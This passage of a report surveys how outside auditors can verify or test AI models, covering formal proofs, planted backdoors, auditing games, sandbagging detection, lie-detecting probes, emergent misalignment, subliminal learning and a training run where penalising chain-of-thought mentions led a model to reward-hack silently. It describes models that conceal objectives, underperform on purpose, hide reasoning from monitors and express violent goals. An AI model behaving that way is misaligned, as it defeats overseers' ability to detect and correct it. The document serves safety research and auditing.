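But the theorem is about arbitrary programs, as Melo and colleagues stress. It doesn't stop anyone from verifying a particular model, or from designing a family of models that are all verifiable. A network with a fixed size and a maximum input length is also decidable in theory, since an auditor could try every input. This is infeasible in practice, because the number of possible full-length prompts for gpt-oss-120b has about 695,000 digits. The theoretical problem returns when the model runs as an agent in an open-ended loop, because there may be no limit on how long it runs. Melo and colleagues propose building in a cap on the number of steps.

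Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. The result also covers verifiers that have to work for every finite size of hardware. But a regulator may not need all three properties. It could give up completeness, which means certifying every safe system, by refusing approval whenever nobody can produce a proof. This policy would reject some safe systems but would not approve any unsafe ones.

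Even full access to a model does not guarantee that an auditor can find a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the model's output by altering the input slightly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if certain mathematical problems about lattices and random graphs are as hard as researchers believe, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in some simple kinds of model that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the complete weights and training data. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, and it is no evidence that any company has done this. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying how the trainer ran the training, but they note that this is much harder when the trainer supplies expertise as well as computing power.

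### Designing a system so that someone can prove it safe

The difficulties above arise when a developer trains a model first and someone tries to verify it afterwards. Some researchers argue for designing the system from the start so that it can be proved safe.

An architecture can settle a safety property if it contains a part that enforces the property and that training cannot change. For example, suppose the one-unit filter had a fixed rule to refuse whenever *d* = 1, whatever the value of *w*·*d* + *b*. It would then refuse dangerous requests at every setting of *w* and *b*, and anyone could confirm this from the description.

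Melo and colleagues propose a general version, in which a "judge" function checks whether each output is acceptable for its input. If it isn't, the system returns a stock response that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always finishes its calculation, however the developer trained it. Their simplest example is an image classifier whose confidence should lie between 0 and 1. A last step that clips the number to that range guarantees this for all weights.

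They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, and that a model that always halts is not necessarily aligned. In the filter, the difficulty is hidden in *d*, because a real system has to work out from the text of a request whether it is dangerous. If a trained network does that, the guarantee depends on the network's weights, so the description of the architecture is no longer enough to establish whether the system is safe.

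Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most ambitious programme of this kind. It has three parts:

- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain that description is.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

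"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of each part of its framework. World models range from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or that provably follow from physics. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees, and at level 10 the proof is short enough for people to read.

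Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give the confidence that other dangerous technologies require. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

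The proposal is also particularly attractive to outside parties because a proof is much easier to check than to find. A few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, so the auditor needs to understand only that code, not the AI system or the proof. Regulators and the public could argue openly about the specification and the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that such proofs could support agreements between parties that don't trust each other, as inspections did for nuclear treaties.

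An outsider can check a proof only with the things it refers to, and these depend on what the developer wants to prove.

| What the proof covers | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A network's output obeys a rule for every input in some range | The rule, the proof, the architecture and the weights |
| A separate checker blocks every output that breaks a rule | The rule, the checker's code, a proof that the code enforces the rule, and evidence that no output can bypass it |
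| The system's effects on the world stay within a limit | The specification, the world model and the evidence for it, the proof, and any weights that the proof depends on |

The second kind can keep the main model's weights secret, which may appeal to companies. Dalrymple and colleagues accept any core model, however it was produced and whether or not anyone can interpret it, as long as the verifier has to approve what it does.

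Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy case in which an automated tool turned a network that had learned to add numbers into a Python program that did the same. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Nobody has shown that this can work for the abilities of a large language model.

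### Objections to provable safety

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that these plans expect too much of proof. Dickson's first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the landing fail, but not that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

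He also doubts that anyone can build good enough world models. He argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed data on the starting state of what they were simulating, and a map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

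A commenter on Dickson's post called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The criticism is only partly fair. Their paper does include that goal, which requires little more than a list of forbidden sequences and a machine that enforces it. But it also proposes an AI system that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below some bound, and Dickson's objection applies to that proposal. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, likewise considers the biology far beyond the state of the art, but welcomes the use of AI to write verified software.

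Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their first answer is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If someone proves that a system is safe for *n* steps, and the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, then the system is safe with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% when *ε* is one in a million, but only about 37% when *ε* is one in a thousand. For long tasks, the method therefore requires an extremely accurate world model. It also requires a trustworthy estimate of *ε*, which may be just as hard to get.

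Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do and rest on a model people can trust. Their third answer seems stronger. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others see and challenge those assumptions.

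Steve Omohundro, replying to Dickson, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but drew a different conclusion. He wants to design software, hardware and cryptography that provably withstand attacks, including by AI. An untrusted AI could propose a design together with a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. In the same discussion, another commenter accepted that one can prove a program secure against outside attack, but saw no way to prove that it is harmless to everything else. To show that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, one would first have to specify every way the rest of the internet can break.

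Omohundro also cited forecasts that AI would match a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026. That has happened, and AI systems now solve major open problems in mathematics, in some cases with machine-checked proofs. This weakens the old objection that formal proofs take too much expert labour. But Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with finding proofs, and his doubts were about specifications and world models. Before an AI could prove that "this system will do no harm", someone would have to state that claim as exactly as a famous conjecture is stated.

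Dickson's last objection, the most important for an outside party, is that someone checking a correct proof must still know that it describes the system in front of them. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the model that answers is the one in the proof. Dickson concludes that outsiders would need continuous inspections, with access to the hardware, source code and design, and he doubts that AI companies would agree to them. Cryptographic proofs about a model could provide some of the same assurance without revealing its weights.

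## Experiments that vary how much of the model an auditor can see

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so an auditor has to test it, and the possible tests depend on what the developer lets the auditor see. Several research groups have measured how much each kind of access helps. They give auditors different kinds of access to models with a property the researchers already know about, then check how often the auditors identify it correctly.

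### Three tasks that need different access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) jointly varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how much computing power it had. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to give the verdict. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores or probabilities behind the answer, and later levels added the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They increased computing power by giving the probe more weights.

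One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data so that their gaps varied widely, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the classifiers' internals lowered the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a gap that can range from 0 to 1. More queries lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from averages of the model's outputs, and more outputs give better estimates of those averages.

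Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In this task, the auditor sends a query to a classifier, and the developer may secretly run the classifier on a different input and report that result. As the substitute, Goyal and colleagues used the most similar input for which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A probe given only the yes-or-no answer scored an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. It had to judge classifiers it had not seen before, and either answer is plausible from an unfamiliar classifier.

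Adding the score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. The average with all of these additions was about 0.69, which includes the smallest probes and those trained on a single query per classifier.

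Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about real audits. The probe judged each answer separately, so an auditor who compared the answers to many neighbouring queries might do better than chance without seeing the model's internals. The simulated developer swapped the input but reported the true activations for the substitute. A developer who also invented the activations would be harder to catch, though Goyal and colleagues expect that faking consistent activations across several layers would be difficult.

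The last task was to tell whether a language model was lying. It used recorded replies from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt had instructed the model either to tell the truth or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

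| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and token probabilities only | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts and access to a single hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. The benefit of access also depended on the model. Using the text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so full access could improve the score much more for Mistral's. A regulator who tested one model and then set a standard level of access for all of them could easily choose the wrong level.

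These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie that were not in the probe's training data, such as a model denying that it knew something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which this sort of pressure led the model to change its usual answer, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. More training data usually made the scores on new kinds of lie slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for some other reason. This is a serious problem for auditors, who are unlikely to have labelled examples of the deception that matters most.

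Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another, such as by accepting less access in return for more queries. Their results support such a trade for fairness gaps, which auditors can measure from the model's outputs. In the cheating task, however, extra queries helped the probe only when it had access to more than the yes-or-no answer.

### Searching for a hidden objective

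The probes in these tasks were built to detect something known in advance. Searching for a hidden objective is harder because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Researchers have studied this problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in its training process, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface failed.

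This result comes from a single game in which only one team lost, though it is often taken as evidence for white-box access. The winners had access to both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Nobody can rerun the game with the same people, since they now know the answer.

AuditBench avoids the last problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 different behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version secretly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 56 models. The agent, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated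 each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sets system prompts and holds conversations | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | A second model writes many openings, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
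| Assisted user sampling | The target writes what the user might say next | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The tool writes the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box in the sense that they don't need the model's activations, but they do need control over the raw text that goes into the model, including the markers that show whose turn it is. A company that gives auditors only its normal chat product would prevent much of this testing.

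White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate across five such tools was 46.9%, up from 40.2%. When the training against confessing was stronger, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate by three to four percentage points compared with chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

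An auditor could do worse with more information because the agent had a limited budget and some tools led it to waste that budget. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them. In other cases the evidence was good but the agent failed to interpret it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one interpretability tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, and the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

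AuditBench therefore measures the agent's skill as well as the value of the access. Sheshadri and colleagues think that better agents may need less help to use the same tools, so the ranking could change. The benchmark still shows that giving an auditor access to activations doesn't automatically improve the audit.

White-box access sometimes revealed behaviour that chat missed. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two assisted black-box tools. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. User sampling, in which the target writes the user's side of the conversation, did help because the target invented users who worked at Anthropic.

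### Detecting models that underperform on purpose

A model that hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, could pass a test for dangerous capabilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game on this problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with partners at FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed badly unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but the team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors had the weights of all five models, but at first the rules did not let them train the models.

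| Method | Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks | Oak, which underperformed on hacking tasks | The three harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious | Raised some suspicion | Produced many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Improved scores less than for some harmless models | Improved the hacking score by 8 points | Often improved scores just as much |
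| Deception probes on activations | Gave clearly raised readings | Failed the auditors' own checks | Reacted to double negatives |
| Training on one correct example | Improved scores strongly | Improved the hacking score by 35 points, but only in tests after the game | Improved some scores, in one case by 10 points |

The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. The activation probes had pointed to Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them and named Cedar as the only model fit for release. When the rules let them train the models, they caught Cedar and cleared one of the harmless ones. They also gave up their correct verdict on Oak, because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking tasks, so their final score was two out of five.

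Training was thus the most useful form of access, but it was better at removing underperformance than at proving that any had occurred, since a harmless model may also improve when shown a correct answer. This may not matter much to a regulator who wants to know the most a model can do, because the score after training is the relevant one either way. But an auditor who accuses a company of concealing a capability needs to distinguish a model that had been underperforming from a harmless one that improved with training.

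An architectural detail, the parameter count, misled the auditors about one of the harmless models, Yew. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that passed on their input unchanged, which raised the parameter count without affecting what the model did. The auditors also had Llama 3.1 8B itself as a trusted reference. They expected a model of that size to be more capable than the reference, so they interpreted Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of deliberate failure. They put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, though Taylor and colleagues think the rules of the game encouraged exaggerated figures.

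So an accurate parameter count made the verdict worse. Someone with the weights can find such padding by checking which layers leave their input unchanged, but someone with only the layer and parameter counts can't, and would probably make the same inference as the auditors.

### When queries are enough

White-box access gave no measurable benefit in a recent study of much smaller models. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could audit networks that predict deaths among patients with a type of brain haemorrhage. Liu and Yang trained the networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk of death that rises once a certain laboratory value passes a threshold. The largest network had 38,401 weights.

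When Astra had the weights in its prompt but could not run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, finding one kind of relationship in only one of three attempts. When Astra had a calculator that could run the network, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, including those on the largest networks, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted. In 18 of these 60 runs, Astra could see only the network's predictions, not its weights, and its results were just as accurate.

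Liu and Yang also tested a more realistic fault. They trained one network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated the risk for that group. Astra with a calculator identified the group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. A hospital could therefore run this kind of audit without asking the vendor for the model file.

This task is much easier than auditing a language model. The networks had at most 20 inputs, each with a known meaning and range, and their predictions changed smoothly with the inputs. Astra could try thousands of simulated patients in one calculation, vary one value at a time, and see nearly everything the network did. A simple script that searched combinations of patient characteristics found roughly the same group in under a second, although Liu and Yang had designed it knowing what kind of fault to look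 for.

A language model accepts far more possible prompts than anyone could sample, and a dangerous behaviour may appear in response to very few of them. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a network that predicts deaths from 20 numbers cannot do. The study is still useful evidence against the idea that more access is always better. Liu and Yang compare it with a concurrent, independent study by Nusrat and Nusrat, in which an auditor with few queries and no tools did worse than one who could read the weights. Liu and Yang conclude that, at least for networks of this kind, how many queries and how much computation an auditor can use matters more than whether the weights are visible.

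### An auditor who has only a description

None of these studies includes an auditor who receives only an architecture description. Even the auditors with the least access could see a model's answers. But for most of the experiments, we can work out without running anything how an auditor with only the description would have done.

Suppose that an auditor wants to know whether someone has altered a model, for instance by training a hidden behaviour into it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

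Odds after reading the description = odds before × *P*(description | altered) / *P*(description | unaltered)

The last two terms are the probabilities of seeing this description if the model is altered and if it is not. When altered and unaltered models share an architecture, these probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If one model in ten is altered, the probability that the auditor is looking at an altered model is 10% both before and after reading the description.

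All 56 main models in AuditBench have the architecture of Llama 3.3 70B, as does the original model without any planted behaviour. If an auditor had an architecture description of one of the 56, picked at random, and the full list of 14 planted behaviours, each behaviour would still have a probability of 1 in 14.

The same reasoning supplies the missing baseline for the experiments by Goyal and colleagues.

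| Task | What the description would contain | Best an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating fairness gaps | The same layer sizes for every classifier: 5 inputs, hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and 1 output | Give the same estimate for every classifier |
| Detecting substituted answers | The same layer sizes again | AUROC of 0.50 |
| Detecting lies by a given language model | The same architecture for every reply | AUROC of 0.50 |

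An auditor who sees the same information in every case has to give every case the same score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half, so identical scores always give an AUROC of 0.50. In the task with substituted answers, the probe that saw only yes or no did no better than 0.50. Even the probe that saw only the text did much better than that in the lie-detection task.

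The ratio in Bayes' rule can differ from 1 if altered models tend to have different architectures from unaltered ones. Suppose a design feature appears in 30% of altered models and 10% of unaltered ones. The ratio is then 3, and finding the feature raises the probability that a model was altered from 10% to 25%. This would be a reason to look more closely at the model, but it would still probably be unaltered. The auditor would also need reliable figures for how often the feature occurs in each group, and no such figures seem to exist for hidden objectives.

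A small sample can suggest a pattern of this kind by accident. In the sandbagging game, both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3 70B and the other three, which were harmless, did not. Anyone who knew this could have sorted all five models correctly by architecture. But the team that prepared the models chose this arrangement, so it is not evidence that the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B underperforms on purpose.

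The baseline also assumes that the alteration affects only the weights, since a complete and honest description would reveal an added component.

### How far auditors can trust evidence from inside a model

The experiments give some support to auditors who ask for more than query access, but they also show that reading a model's activations is unreliable. The two best-known company teams that study models' internals have lowered their ambitions accordingly. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic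 Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

This change is a particular problem for claims that a model lacks something. To show that a model has no hidden objective, an auditor would need a nearly complete account of the model, because any unexplained part could contain the objective.

Auditors may still come to depend more on such methods, because the alternatives are getting weaker. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

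One promising method translates a model's activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description must contain the relevant information if the second copy can reconstruct the activation from it.

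Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that, according to these descriptions, Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Claude's text rarely mentioned this awareness. On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with this tool beat the alternatives and could succeed without the model's training data. However, Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the agents' success rate at only 12% to 15%.

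A more basic doubt is whether the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not directly reward faithful or even understandable descriptions. The process starts from Claude's written guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of bad starting guesses, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the guesses were entirely implausible, the finished tool reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal version, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

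The two copies can apparently pass information to each other in sentences that are false when read in the ordinary way, so an accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is correct. An auditor would need to check important findings another way, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for their case studies, but an outside auditor may lack the access to do so. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

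In the controlled experiments, researchers had to plant the faults so they could score the auditors. This is another weakness, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly recognisable part of its internal activity, while a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may spread more widely.

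Planted faults can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it and their chains of thought contained nothing incriminating. A model that decided for itself to fail a test might write down its plan. But it might also resist the training that worked so well on Cedar, because it would have a goal to protect rather than just a learned response to a missing password. We don't know which effect is larger, so the success rates from these games can't be applied directly to a commercial model.

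## What training data and training records add

In those experiments, researchers planted the faults through training, so an auditor who read the training data could have spotted many of them without running a test. The winners of the hidden-objective game had the data as well as the weights. But a commercial model's training data may be much less revealing. Harmless-looking data can change a model for the worse, and the same data can have different effects depending on the model and how long it is trained.

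### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes said it wanted to kill people or take over the world when answering questions unrelated to programming, although the training data contained no such statements. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the team had picked out as interesting after seeing the answers, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because those questions were not chosen for the answers they produced.

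Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another copy on secure code. Both copies had the same architecture and starting weights, so any consistent difference between them had to come from the data. In one test, both copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

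GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both of their training runs. Three more did so in one run. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. A parameter count may therefore help predict how a model would react to bad data, though it can't show whether the model received any. But smaller models aren't necessarily safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter model showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but showed it at a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that other groups have produced the effect even with harmless or unrelated data.

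Even a complete copy of the data would not have been enough to tell whether a model was misaligned, because the misalignment appeared late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of the models. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the coding skill after 8 of 40 steps but was not yet significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. By the end, it scored about three points worse on a ten-point scale. An auditor would also need to know which checkpoint the developer released.

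The size of the training steps matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to 3% of its usual value, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept almost all of its coding performance. But a record of small steps or brief training does not prove that a model is safe. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

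### How much an auditor can predict from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone could predict such effects before training. Its more than 5,000 questions each name a model, a dataset and a fault, such as flattery or deception, and ask whether fine-tuning the model on the data would make the fault significantly more common. Leading AI models that read a sample of the data scored AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

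A forecaster built for the task reached 0.80. In it, an AI agent searches the dataset, and a second step rates how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour. A formula then combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in other training runs and how often the model already showed it.

On a test set in which the fault became more common in half the cases, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. In the original test set, the fault became more common in only about 22% of cases. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case, a warning raises the probability of an increase from 22% to about 39%, and an all-clear lowers it to about 11%. This would help an auditor decide what to test first, but an 11% chance of each fault is a poor basis for approving a model.

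Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model or fault did, which is a good reason to ask for the data. They mention Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish their training data but not their weights. An auditor with both the data and the weights might do better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict some of the differences in its alignment scores afterward.

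The forecasts covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on datasets of about 1,000 examples. No auditor could closely read DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens of pre-training text. Reinforcement learning is even harder to judge in advance, because the model learns from scores on its own attempts, which it makes only during training.

Two other findings weaken the case for relying on data checks. Chen and colleagues found that training data can pass a moderation filter and still make a model misaligned. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data can remain harmful even when diluted with clean data.

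Once a model has been trained, its weights may provide more direct evidence. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data converge on a similar internal representation of misalignment. An auditor might be able to look for this representation without knowing which data caused it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

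Reading the training data does not always reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

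Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. A later group found it in a small version of Gemma 3. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can pass from model to model in the same way as a harmless trait like a love of cats.

According to Clarke and colleagues, the main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same initial weights. A plausible explanation is that the numbers contain faint statistical traces of how the teacher's weights have changed from those initial values, and that these traces shift a student's weights in the same direction only if the student started from the same values.

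The same list of numbers could therefore be harmless for one model and change another. To judge the data, an auditor needs to know which model wrote it and which weights both models started from. An architecture description can't supply this, because two models with identical layers may have started from different random weights. This matters in practice because developers often train one model on another's output, as DeepSeek did with its specialist models.

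Researchers still disagree about the cause of subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, an auditor also has to know how the developer fine-tuned the model. The paper's tests of this explanation were limited to open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

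### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Some faults come from the way a developer scores the model's work, which neither the data nor the final weights record. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a case in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score, accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

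- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training.
- Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. But someone who read only the chain of thought would have seen far less talk of hacking and might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

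An architecture description and the model's NLS depth would have been the same at the start and end of this run. An auditor with the final model could set tasks that have known shortcuts and find that the model often takes them silently. But the auditor could not tell whether the model had always done this or had learned to during the run, which matters for deciding whether to trust the developer's earlier monitoring.

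A reviewer with the training records can answer that question. The reward code shows which text the penalty applied to, and the logged attempts show when the silent hacks increased. In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures don't show how often Gemini 4 hides its shortcuts.

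The penalty was an accident, so interviews might well have missed it. Staff who believed the scoring ignored the chain of thought would have said so in good faith. An auditor needs to inspect the code and logs as well as ask staff about them.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside assessments of whole training runs to become standard. Assessors would examine checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the reward signals, the datasets and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests on the final model will not be enough to detect scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it intends to carry out such assessments itself, but Google's accident is a good example of what these assessments might catch.

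Methods for interpreting these records are new. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

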